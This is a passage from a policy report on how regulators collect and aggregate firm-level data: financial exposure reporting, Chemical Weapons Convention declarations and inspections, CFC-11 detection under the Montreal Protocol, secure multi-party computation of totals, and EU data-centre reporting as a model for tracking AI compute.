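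This works only if the entries are complete and use the same name for the same firm. A fund might appear in one repository under its own name and in another under a subsidiary's, so regulators have introduced a standard code for each legal entity. The records might also be in two countries whose laws restrict sharing. The public sees totals or individual trades without the parties' names.

Many hedge fund managers also had to start reporting after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required them to register with the SEC. In 2011 the SEC adopted a confidential report called Form PF, which covers matters such as a fund's investments and borrowing. Managers with at least $150 million in private funds generally have to file it, and those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter. Since December 2023, these larger managers have also had to report certain emergencies, such as very large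 losses, within 72 hours.

The SEC publishes only totals from Form PF, so investors and creditors still cannot read a particular fund's report. Regulators, however, eventually received more information about hedge funds than the 1999 review had proposed to make public. In 2024 the SEC and the CFTC approved an expanded version of the form, but in September 2025 they postponed it for the third time, to 1 October 2026.

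In 2013, the BIS opened the International Data Hub, described in the first section, to collect and share data on the largest banks. According to the BIS, only designated staff at the banks' home supervisors may read the hub's detailed reports, and senior officials from those supervisors oversee how it collects and shares the data. Under this rule, a country that is not home to any of the hub's banks would not qualify for the reports, even if foreign banks do a lot of business there.

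The table compares what regulators receive from the main sources with what the public can see.

| Source | What regulators receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| US country exposure reports | Each bank's claims on each country | Country totals, and named banks' largest exposures |
| BIS derivatives statistics | Each dealer's positions go to its national authorities, and national totals go to the BIS | Global totals and measures of concentration |
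| Trade repositories | Individual contracts, with the parties' identities | Totals, or trades without names |
| Form PF | Reports on each manager's private funds | Totals for groups of funds |
| International Data Hub | Large banks' exposures to named counterparties, sectors and countries | Nothing |

### Whether totals can raise the alarm

Economists writing after the crisis imagined a "global risk map", a table of how much each important financial firm could lose through each of the others. The number of entries would grow much faster than the number of firms. Fifty firms have 2,450 possible exposures to one another, since each could owe money to the other 49. Seven thousand firms have about 49 million, and dividing these by currency or type of contract would add more.

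Cecchetti and colleagues thought such a map was unlikely to exist outside narrow projects among supervisors, because of its cost and the laws against sharing firm-level data. They instead proposed two-step monitoring, starting with better totals for each sector and country. They also wanted detailed data from the outset on a small number of key institutions, perhaps the 50 largest.

For this to work, the totals must be detailed enough to show a supervisor which firms to question and what to ask about. A supervisor would learn very little from a rise in worldwide bank lending. If it were warned that German banks' London offices had become dependent on short-term dollar funding, it would know the banks' nationality, the location and the type of risk, and could then ask each German bank for its dollar debts and when they fell due.

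The two-step proposal depends on the totals showing that something is wrong. *Systemic Risks in Global Banking* (Cerutti, Claessens and McGuire, 2012) describes several ways the totals may fail to show this, although McGuire also co-wrote the proposal. Figures for a whole national banking system hide differences between its banks. If one bank is short $100 billion and another has a surplus of $100 billion, the system appears to have no shortage of dollars. But in a crisis the second bank may be unwilling to lend to the first, which would leave the first bank short.

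Even a single bank's total can be misleading, because a banking group may have enough money overall but be unable to move it to the office that needs it. During the crisis, some regulators in Eastern Europe stopped foreign banks from taking money out of their local subsidiaries. The supervisor therefore needs data on each office.

Researchers who have only totals must also guess how firms' exposures are distributed. They often assume that each bank has spread its lending as evenly as possible. Suppose a bank has $50 billion in capital and has lent $90 billion to other banks, one of which fails and repays nothing. The lender will survive if it lent $30 billion to each of three banks, but it will fail if it lent all $90 billion to the failed bank. Cerutti and colleagues cite research that compared the even-spread assumption with others and found that the choice could substantially change the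 conclusions.

Supervisors cannot rely on market prices to confirm warning signs in the totals early enough. Just before the crisis, the extra interest that investors demanded for taking risks was at record lows in almost every market, although the risks had been building for years.

However, Cecchetti and colleagues describe studies of national banking systems which found that losses spreading from one failed bank to its lenders mattered less than losses that many banks suffered together because they held similar assets. Totals show the second kind of risk much better than the first. But the researchers did not know whether the finding also applied across borders, because they lacked the firm-level data to test it.

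The episodes suggest that totals can reveal a problem that many firms share, such as European banks' need for dollars, much more easily than one firm's extreme position. LTCM and AIG each made up about 1 percent of the market or less. An alarm based on market size would not have led a supervisor to either of them, so a regulator worried about such firms needs to collect firm-level data continuously.

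### Do crises lead to firm-level data?

Regulators gained much more information about individual firms as a result of the 2007–09 crisis, through trade repositories, Form PF and the data hub. They gained less from the debt crisis of 1982, because they already had each bank's country exposures. The new firm-level disclosure that followed that crisis mainly benefited the public.

Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95 led to more reporting of national totals. This was a reasonable response, because investors in Mexico had lacked up-to-date information about the country's finances. In April 1995 the member governments' main advisory committee asked the IMF to set standards for the economic and financial data that countries publish. A year later the IMF had a voluntary standard, which covered national statistics rather than the accounts of individual firms.

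The only new reporting to begin promptly after LTCM's rescue was the BIS derivatives statistics, which central banks had approved 20 months earlier. In its first release, the BIS noted that recent events had made such information more urgent. Congress did not require hedge funds to publish reports, and regulators did not receive regular reports from them until after a much larger crisis.

In response to the 2007–09 financial crisis, the G20 endorsed 20 recommendations on financial data, which called for better published statistics as well as detailed reports on large banks. Cerutti and colleagues describe the BIS's part in this work, which was meant to show more clearly how banks organise their business across countries. The published figures cover thousands of banks, far more than the data hub, and researchers and investors can use them without a supervisor's permission.

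## Chemical treaties: national totals, plant declarations and outside checks

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments submit national totals and plant declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors can visit many of the declared plants. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, relies on national totals and has no inspectors, but scientists can measure the banned gases in the atmosphere.

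The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Many chemicals that go into weapons also have ordinary uses, so the treaty cannot ban them all. Triethanolamine, for example, is an ingredient of cosmetics and cement, but a chemist can also turn it into a blister agent. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, the treaty sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with stricter checks on the more dangerous ones.

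### What governments declare

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains some less common poisons and ingredients for weapons, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. Governments must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

The national totals, which the treaty calls "aggregate national data", cover Schedules 2 and 3. For each Schedule 3 chemical, a government declares how much the country produced, imported and exported in the previous year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it also declares how much companies processed and consumed. It breaks down imports and exports by partner country.

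The table shows when a government must declare an individual plant and when inspectors may visit it. The thresholds are annual amounts, and the numbers of facilities and inspections come from the OPCW (2025).

| Chemicals | Plant declaration required above | Inspection possible above | Declarable facilities, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medical laboratories; any amount for most other producers | Any declared facility | 28 | 28 | 11 |
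| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

Similar thresholds apply to the national totals, but they cover the whole country. If forty companies each import 1 tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical, the country must declare 40 tonnes of imports, even though no company is near the 30-tonne threshold. Companies therefore can't keep a chemical out of the total by splitting the business among themselves, as long as their government collects figures from small importers. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) leaves it to each government to decide how to collect the data.

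The treaty also limits each country's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals to one tonne. To stay within this national limit, the British government keeps track of individual holders by licensing each organisation that has these chemicals. It issued 11 licences in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

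### One chemical, from company to inspectorate

Britain builds its national totals from reports on individual sites. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) require a return from every organisation that imports, exports or produces a Schedule 3 chemical, whatever the amount.

Suppose two British companies import triethanolamine from Germany. Company A imports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40 percent triethanolamine, and Company B imports 25 tonnes of the pure chemical. Their figures reach The Hague as follows:

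1. Each company fills in an online form for its site, giving the amount, the concentration and the country of origin. It also names the British companies that supplied it with such chemicals or bought them from it.
2. Britain's national authority, an office in the department, counts Company A's mixture as 40 tonnes of triethanolamine. It adds Company B's 25 tonnes, which makes 65.
3. By the end of March, the authority tells the OPCW that Britain imported 65 tonnes of triethanolamine from Germany in the previous year. It doesn't name either company.
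4. The OPCW compares the 65 tonnes with the exports to Britain that Germany has declared.

The names of suppliers and customers help the authority find companies that should have sent a form but did not. A company that fails to return the form without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives false information, commits an offence. The rules also prevent some double counting, because when a company buys from a British trader, only the trader reports the import.

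Neither company would appear in a plant declaration, because Schedule 3 plant declarations cover only producers. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied figures for the national totals. Only nine declared past activities as Schedule 2 sites, and none as Schedule 3 producers. The OPCW therefore received only national totals for Britain's 2024 activity in Schedule 3 chemicals, while the British authority held the organisations' individual forms.

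### Comparing exports with imports

The trade totals let the OPCW check one government's figures against another's. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy arises when one country declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or when both declare it but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

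Exporting and importing countries' declarations disagree for most chemical transfers above the threshold. Governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, 807 of them above the threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 percent, involving 89 countries. For 2019, the Stimson Center reports discrepancies in 581 out of 817, or 71 percent, involving 92 countries. The rate hardly changed over those four years, although governments had agreed in 2008 on voluntary guidelines to reduce it.

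Most of the explanations the OPCW lists are administrative. A ship may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries count its cargo in different years. Officials may confuse units of weight, or customs officers and traders may not know the rules. Some governments lack the legal power to collect all the figures they need.

Countries also treat mixtures differently. Under the agreed rules, a government can leave a mixture out of its declaration if it contains 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Suppose a company exports 200 tonnes of a mixture that is 25 percent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical. An exporting country with a stricter limit would declare the 50 tonnes of triethanolamine, while an importing country that follows the agreed rule would declare nothing. The OPCW would record a discrepancy even though nobody had hidden anything.

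A mismatch between national totals cannot show which company is responsible. If Germany declared exports of 20 tonnes to Britain instead of 65, the gap of 45 tonnes would be large enough to count as a discrepancy. A German exporter might have forgotten to report, or Company A might have given the wrong concentration. The totals don't include company names, so the OPCW writes to ask both governments to review their data and consult each other. The British authority could then recheck the forms from Companies A and B.

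Follow-up can also be slow. Governments have agreed that they should normally give an initial response within 90 days when the OPCW asks them to clarify a declaration, but this limit does not apply to discrepancies that involve another country. Many of the totals arrive late. In 2024, 26 of the 102 governments that declared their past activities missed the deadline.

The comparison misses some problems. If Company B failed to report, Britain would declare 40 tonnes and Germany 65. The 25-tonne difference is below the threshold, so the OPCW would not count it, and Company B's import would go unnoticed. The comparison also cannot reveal a chemical that a company makes and diverts within one country, because no second government has a figure for it.

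With so many discrepancies, a diversion would also be hard to distinguish from a clerical error. The published figures count mismatches without giving their causes, so they do not show how many, if any, involved a diversion. The comparison is therefore a weak first step for two-step monitoring, though it gives governments a reason to look for gaps in their records.

### The fear of industrial espionage

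Inspections can settle questions that totals cannot, but chemical companies worried about what inspectors might learn. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, examined this risk in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The secrets it considered included a new catalyst, the order and timing of adding chemicals to a reactor, small changes in temperature or pressure, and customer lists. An inspector might learn some of these by glancing at a gauge, without copying any documents.

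National totals do not contain this kind of detail, but they can still reveal a company's output if it is the country's only producer of a chemical. Britain came close to this in 2024, when only one organisation made a Schedule 3 declaration.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex addresses both risks. Under it, the OPCW must request only the information it needs and give staff access only when their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. Member governments can receive one another's annual declarations, which they need to judge whether others are complying, but they must also protect confidential information.

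A government can classify the information it sends as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected", in increasing order of confidentiality. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) also provide for a classification marking on inspection reports. Governments must submit confidential declarations through a secure online system or have an official representative deliver them. One of the eight countries that declared stocks of chemical weapons has had its name classified as highly protected, so the OPCW's public report calls it only "a State Party".

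Companies can protect secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see without keeping them out. The treaty sets out the methods for challenge inspections, in which the OPCW investigates a particular place at the request of a member state that suspects another of a violation. Staff at the site may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. Staff may also ask that samples be tested only for chemicals on the three schedules.

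A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. For example, a company that covers a control panel to hide a secret reaction temperature might let the inspectors test a sample from the reactor instead. The inspectors would learn whether the sample contained a nerve agent but not how the company made its product.

No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024, but the OPCW carried out 200 routine inspections of industrial facilities. In 108 of them it recommended that the government provide more information in its declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Three inspections took place at plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of errors in the declarations. Reports on individual sites can therefore be wrong too, but an inspector who visits the site has a good chance of finding the errors.

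Such visits are rare for most plants. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need about 37 years to visit every inspectable Schedule 3 plant once, about 32 years for plants in the "other organic chemicals" category, and five or six years for Schedule 2 plants. So a company that misreports its activities could go undetected for decades unless its own government checks its figures.

### National totals under the Montreal Protocol

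Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each ozone-depleting substance their country produced, imported and exported. The treaty's secretariat calculates national consumption from these figures:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The limits apply to countries, so the secretariat does not need to know which factory made each tonne, and it cannot send inspectors. But a company that produces a banned gas illegally is unlikely to tell its government, so the national total will be wrong even if the government reports honestly.

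One of these gases is CFC-11, which manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. The treaty required developed countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. Declared production had been close to zero since 2006.

CFC-11 could still enter the air legally, because old foam and refrigerators leak it for decades, so emissions alone were not evidence of new production. But emissions should have fallen gradually as these products disappeared or ran out of gas.

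Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions without asking any government. About one fiftieth of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere breaks down each year. They measure how the total amount changes and use the relationship

emissions = amount that breaks down + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the air contains 5 million tonnes of a gas, of which 100,000 tonnes break down in a year. If the amount in the air falls by 50,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If it later falls by only 37,000 tonnes a year while the breakdown stays about the same, emissions have risen to 63,000 tonnes a year, even though the amount in the air is still falling.

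Stephen Montzka and colleagues found such a slowdown in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes after 2012, or about 25 percent. The estimate had an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way, partly because changes in air circulation can affect the measurements. Leaks from old products were unlikely to explain such a large rise, so the researchers concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 again. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

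### From a region to the producers

Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where concentrations rise when the wind brings polluted air. They then traced where that air had been using computer models of the weather.

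Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide rise. The researchers could not locate the rest because monitoring stations covered only part of the world.

The two provinces together had more than 150 million people, so inspectors still could not tell which sites to visit. The measurements also did not necessarily show where the CFC-11 was made. A chemical plant could make the gas in one province and sell it to a foam factory in another, where much of it would escape. The measurements might then lead inspectors to the foam factory but not to the chemical plant.

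Identifying the companies required local investigation. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11. Several said it was cheaper or worked better than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and their suppliers and closed some illegal production sites. The amounts of CFC-11 they found were small compared with the thousands of tonnes a year in the atmospheric estimates, so they probably missed some.

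In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions were 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, back to about their level before the rise. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, though the air measurements alone cannot prove it. But the first published evidence of the rise came only about six years after it began.

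### When another source can contradict the total

The OPCW can inspect many of the plants that governments declare, but to check a trade total it usually has only another government's total, which may contain the same kind of errors. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, but scientists can check reported totals against measurements that don't depend on company or government reports, such as the concentration of CFC-11 at a monitoring station on a Japanese island.

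The atmospheric warning was also easier to interpret than a discrepancy in chemical transfers. Scientists could predict roughly how emissions should decline, so a persistent rise stood out. Another discrepancy is hard to single out when 70 percent of the larger transfers already have one. A regulator that relies on national totals therefore needs an independent measurement accurate enough to reveal errors in them without constant false alarms. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be outside estimates of compute.

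Someone also has to be able to enter the sites and examine the records. In the CFC-11 case, this was the Chinese government, and the outcome depended on its willingness to act. International inspectors can also depend on a government's cooperation. An OPCW team that identifies users of chemical weapons in Syria had no access to the relevant locations there throughout 2024, even though Syria belonged to the treaty.

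## Computing a total without collecting each firm's data

Under both chemical treaties, a national government sees companies' figures before it passes a total to an international body. Firms that don't want to show their figures to a government, auditor or trade association could instead use secure multi-party computation. These cryptographic methods, which date from the 1980s, let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to anyone.

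### Adding up three secret numbers

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a simple method for adding up financial firms' figures. It uses arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 3, for example, numbers start again at 0 when they reach 3, so 3.6 becomes 0.6 and −2 becomes 1.

Suppose Firm A has 0.1, Firm B has 0.2 and Firm C has 0.3. Each firm first sends each of the others a random number between 0 and 3, which nobody else sees:

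| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| From B | 1.1 | – | 2.3 |
| From C | 0.3 | 2.9 | – |

Each firm then takes its secret figure, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result modulo 3:

- A: 0.1 + (1.1 + 0.3) − (1.4 + 2.1) = −2.0, which becomes 1.0
- B: 0.2 + (1.4 + 2.9) − (1.1 + 2.3) = 1.1
- C: 0.3 + (2.1 + 2.3) − (0.3 + 2.9) = 1.5

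The published numbers add up to 3.6, which is 0.6 modulo 3, the correct total. The random numbers cancel because the sender subtracts each one and the recipient adds it.

Firm A might try to work out Firm B's figure from the published 1.1. It knows which random numbers it exchanged with B, so it can undo them: 1.1 − 1.4 + 1.1 = 0.8. But 0.8 still includes the effect of the numbers that B and C exchanged, which A never saw. That effect is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 3, so 0.8 is consistent with any figure B might have. If A does the same with C's number, it gets 2.7. Adding 0.8 and 2.7 cancels the unknown part and gives 3.5, or 0.5 modulo 3. This is B's and C's combined figure, which A could have found by subtracting its own 0.1 from the total. Abbe and colleagues prove that, with any number of firms, each firm learns only what it could work out from the total and its own figure,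 provided that they all follow the procedure.

Computing the Herfindahl index takes two runs. The first gives the total, 0.6. In the second, each firm can enter the square of its figure (0.01, 0.04 and 0.09), and these sum to 0.14. The index is then 0.14/0.6², or about 0.39.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the method with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo for every quarter from June 1986 to December 2010. They used figures that were already public, and the banks did not take part. The numbers each bank would have published look like noise, but they add up to the correct total in every quarter. The researchers suggest that banks might release such totals sooner if nobody could see the individual figures.

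### Wages and cyberattacks

Firms have also used secure computation on data that really were secret. Boston's city government and a women's workforce council wanted to compare men's and women's pay. *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* (Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2020) reports that employers were willing to give their payroll data to a third party, but the local university that was supposed to do the study did not want to be liable for a leak. More than 150 companies eventually contributed to a secure computation of the totals.

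Companies that suffer cyberattacks often keep quiet about them because they fear for their reputation. In *SCRAM*, de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) present Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, a platform built by a team at MIT to add up these companies' losses. Each company submits encrypted data, and the platform does its calculations without decrypting the data. The companies then use their own secret keys to help decrypt the result, but not the data behind it.

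According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents to the first test, though a later paper from the project gives the number of companies as six. The results showed which of nearly 200 recommended security measures had failed and how much the failures had cost. Three kinds of failure each caused total losses of more than $1 million: failures to stop malicious software, to block unauthorised network connections, and to manage logs of system activity.

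Every company said it blocked unauthorised connections, yet attacks through such connections caused many of the expensive losses. The MIT team took this as a sign that even well-understood defences can fail. Some companies may instead have overstated their defences, and the totals alone could not show which explanation was right.

In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues describe a later run with 25 American firms from one industry. The firms rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported their losses from January 2021 to June 2023. They had four incidents, which cost $580,000 in total, an average of $145,000 each. That is 0.064 incidents and an expected loss of $9,280 per firm per year. Each firm could privately compare itself with these averages. But four incidents are few for forecasting, and one more large attack could have changed the average a great deal.

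### Contagion between banks

In principle, secure computation can calculate anything that a computer could calculate from the firms' combined data. This includes how one bank's failure would spread to others, which a total cannot show.

Hastings and colleagues describe a chain of banks. Bank 1 has reserves of 1 and owes 1 to Bank 2, which owes 1 to Bank 3, and so on. The other banks have no reserves. If Bank 1 loses a tenth of its reserves, it can pay only 0.9, so Bank 2 can pay only 0.9, and every bank except the last defaults. But if each bank tests itself assuming the others will pay, only Bank 1 finds a problem.

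Economists already had a method for finding such failures when they can see all the debts:

1. Assume that every bank pays in full.
2. Find the banks that could not afford to.
3. Reduce their payments to what they can afford, divided among their creditors in proportion to the debts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more banks default.

Hastings and colleagues adapted this method for secure computation. Each bank splits its figures into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and the participants calculate with the pieces. The method also has to hide how many rounds the calculation needs, because stopping after two would show everyone that the failures had not spread far. It therefore always runs for as many rounds as there are banks, whatever the banks owe.

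They tested the method on BIS data from 2018, treating 21 countries as if they were banks. It gave the same values as the ordinary calculation for every country. The running time depended heavily on the software:

| | Faster software | Slower software |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time for 21 participants | About 4 minutes | More than 30 hours |
| Participants who follow the procedure but try to learn others' figures | Protected against | Protected against |
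| Participants who break the procedure | Not protected against | Protected against |
| Assumption | More than half are honest | More than half are honest |

These times are extrapolations from smaller tests in which a single computer simulated all the banks. Separate computers would share the work but would also have to communicate over a network. Thirty hours might be acceptable for a weekly or monthly check but too slow on a day like that of Lehman Brothers' failure. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants, so Hastings and colleagues expect the method to work for dozens or hundreds of banks but probably not for thousands.

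### False figures

Secure computation protects whatever figures the firms enter, whether or not they are true. If Firm C enters 0.1 instead of 0.3, the total comes out as 0.4, and nothing in the published numbers looks wrong. Honest mistakes are just as hard to find. Reynolds and colleagues could not clean their data in the usual way because they never saw the individual records.

Abbe and colleagues expect firms to be more truthful under this method than in ordinary reports, because a firm whose figure stays secret gains nothing by lying. Their reasoning is plausible if a firm's only reason to lie is fear of exposure, but not if the firm wants to keep an industry total below the level that would trigger new rules.

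A firm can even choose its lie after seeing the others' numbers. Suppose new rules apply if the total reaches 0.5. Firm C waits until A and B have published 1.0 and 1.1. It calculates that its honest answer of 1.5 would bring the total to 0.6, so it publishes 1.3 instead, which makes the total 0.4 and avoids the rules.

### Collusion and revealing results

Firms that collude in a secure sum can only subtract their own figures from the total, which gives them the combined figure for the remaining firms. In a group of three, two firms can therefore work out the third's figure, but in a group of twenty, nineteen would have to collude to work out the figure of the one left.

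A large group of banks could save time by dividing their data among computers run by three of the banks, which would do the calculation for everyone. Hastings and colleagues estimate that this would cut the running time of the slower software by about 40 percent for 21 banks. But this design is more vulnerable, because any two of the three operators could combine their pieces and reconstruct every bank's figures.

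The result may also reveal firms' data, since secure computation hides the inputs but not the answer. Firms can sometimes work backwards from a result to each other's figures, although Abbe and colleagues write that nobody can do this with such measures. In their three-firm example, Firm A could work out from the total and the Herfindahl index that the other two firms' figures add up to 0.5 and their squares to 0.13. Those figures must be 0.2 and 0.3, though A would not know which firm has which.

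The cyber-loss results also revealed information about individual firms. They showed that two firms had lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each and that a third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. If one of the first two had lost $450,000, it could subtract this from the $580,000 total and learn that the other two had lost $130,000 between them, so the larger of their losses must have been between $80,000 and $125,000. The firm would not know which of its 24 peers had suffered that loss, but a rumour of an attack might be enough to identify it. The rules for withholding totals and the random noise described earlier are therefore still necessary, and the participants can build both into the computation.

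### Questions that nobody planned

A regulator with firm-level reports can go back to them when a new question comes up. After a secure computation, it has only the answers to the questions it asked. To answer another, it has to design a new calculation and persuade or compel the firms to take part again, and by then some may have deleted the data or gone out of business.

Reynolds and colleagues could not measure whether firms with weaker security lost more money. The tools for calculating this securely were still under development, and they didn't know which firms had reported the incidents. They therefore assumed that the largest loss, which they put at $450,000, belonged to a firm with security 30 percent below average, and that a loss of $50,000 belonged to one 15 percent above average. They fitted a curve to these points and the group average, and gave firms the formula to forecast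 their own losses. The forecasts are less reliable than their precision suggests, because they depend on an assumed relationship between security and losses.

A total also gives a regulator no firm-level record to act on. In the earlier example of five firms with a limit of 50 units each, the regulator could instead have the computation reveal only the names of any firms above 50. It would then know where to send inspectors, but the method would catch only firms that had truthfully entered figures above the limit.

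### Ways to check the inputs

Abbe and colleagues recommend the methods that regulators already use against false reports, random examinations and severe penalties. If inspectors examine one firm in five each year and always recognise a false figure, then by the earlier formula for a bank that hides a problem, the penalty must be at least four times what the firm would lose by telling the truth. This gives up some secrecy, because inspectors would see the individual records of the firms they visit. But only a few people would see them, and no central database would hold them all.

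An inspector also has to know which figure the firm entered. The firm can record the figure in a cryptographic commitment, which prevents the firm from changing it afterwards and keeps anyone else from reading it until the firm reveals it. A digital signature shows which firm made the commitment.

In one common type, the Pedersen commitment, a firm with the figure x picks a random number r and publishes

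C = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around a very large number. For any x there is some r that would produce the same C, so C reveals nothing about the figure. But finding a second matching pair would take an impossibly long calculation, so the firm is bound to its original x. If all the firms multiply their commitments together, the result is

C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ = g^(x₁ + … + xₙ) × h^(r₁ + … + rₙ)

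The firms can use secure sums to compute the two totals on the right and publish them, and anyone can then check the totals against the commitments. Firm C could still commit to a false figure at the start, but it could not wait to see the other firms' numbers before choosing one.

A range proof shows that a committed figure lies between two limits without revealing the figure. One way to do this is to write the figure in binary, commit to each digit separately, and prove that each digit is 0 or 1. Four such digits can only represent a number from 0 to 15. A range proof prevents a firm from entering a negative figure to cancel out another firm's, and it catches some errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that makes a figure impossibly large. A firm could also use one to show that it had committed to no more than 50 units, but a firm that actually had 60 could commit to 45 and produce an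 equally valid proof.

Hastings and colleagues suggest checking firms' entries against each other. If one bank enters a debt to another, the computation can check that the other bank has entered the same amount. This is like comparing exports with imports under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that it compares individual firms' figures and keeps them secret. The check works only where two parties report the same thing, and it fails if they agree on a false figure.

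Hardware attestation deals with false figures at the source. A device measures something and signs the result with a built-in secret key, so the firm's staff cannot alter the figure without invalidating the signature. The regulator has to trust the manufacturer, and the firm must not be able to extract the key or tamper with the sensor. The regulator also needs to know about every device, since a firm could leave some out.

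### Applying the method to AI compute

The projects described here dealt with loans, wages, cyber losses and debts between countries, not AI. But adding up training compute would be no harder, and a handful of developers could do it in seconds. Making sure the figures are right is harder.

Some processors can already sign a statement about which software they are running, but this does not show how many operations a developer has used on a particular model. A regulator would also need tamper-resistant software or circuits that count the operations, a way to separate training from serving users, and a list of all the chips that should report. To compile that list, somebody would have to collect firm-level data on who owns the chips and where they are.

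A training run would be counted twice if a cloud company and its customer both entered it, but this problem would be easier to solve. Researchers have developed a way to match sales with purchases in Estonian tax records without revealing either, and a similar method could match the two entries.

With only a few large developers, though, even a correct total could reveal too much, especially to a rival that also had public estimates of some developers' compute.

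Secure computation may be more useful between regulators than between a regulator and firms. Flood and colleagues suggest it for international financial data, because a country that sends its banks' records abroad has little control over what happens to them. Several governments could likewise each collect reports from their own AI developers and calculate a joint total without exchanging the reports. If the total raised a concern, each government could still use its own records to find the source.

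## Reporting data centres and AI training compute

A regulator that wants to know how much AI computation takes place can ask for reports on data centres, the models that developers train, or the customers who rent chips from cloud companies. The European Union collects reports on data centres and models. The United States proposed reporting rules for models, computing clusters and cloud customers under President Biden but did not complete them during his term.

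### What European data centres report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 required member states to make data-centre operators publish information about their energy use. A 2024 Commission regulation set out the reporting details for sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024. Reports are now due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year.

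Each report names the site, its owner, its operator and its municipality. It also includes:

- the power demand of the installed computing equipment, and the floor area
- the energy used by the whole site, and by the computing equipment alone
- water use, reused heat and renewable energy
- the capacity of servers and storage devices
- the amount of data that enters and leaves the site

For each country, the European Commission publishes the number of reporting sites, how many fall into each size band, and total power demand, energy use and water use. It also publishes averages of four efficiency ratios. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 12 GWh a year, 10 GWh of it for computing equipment, has a PUE of 1.2.

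The Commission shows a country's average for a type or size of data centre only if the category contains at least three sites. This resembles statistical offices' minimum-contributor rule, but it counts sites rather than companies, so three sites with one owner would qualify. The regulation sets no minimum for national totals, so if a country had only two reporting sites, each operator could work out the other's electricity use.

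The reports contain little information about AI. Operators measure their servers' capacity with a standard test or an equivalent. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, pointed out that this test does not measure the performance of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work. The Commission can therefore see how much electricity a site used, but not how many operations its AI chips performed.

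### The secrecy clause

In its December 2023 draft, the European Commission (2023) already planned to publish the database only "in an aggregated form". But the draft had no clause to stop officials from releasing a single site's figures if a journalist or competitor requested them under the EU's access-to-documents rules.

Industry groups asked for such a clause in January 2024. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had proposed an identical paragraph, and that the Commission copied it almost word for word into the final text. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* reports that Video Games Europe, another lobby group with Microsoft among its members, also pushed for the change.

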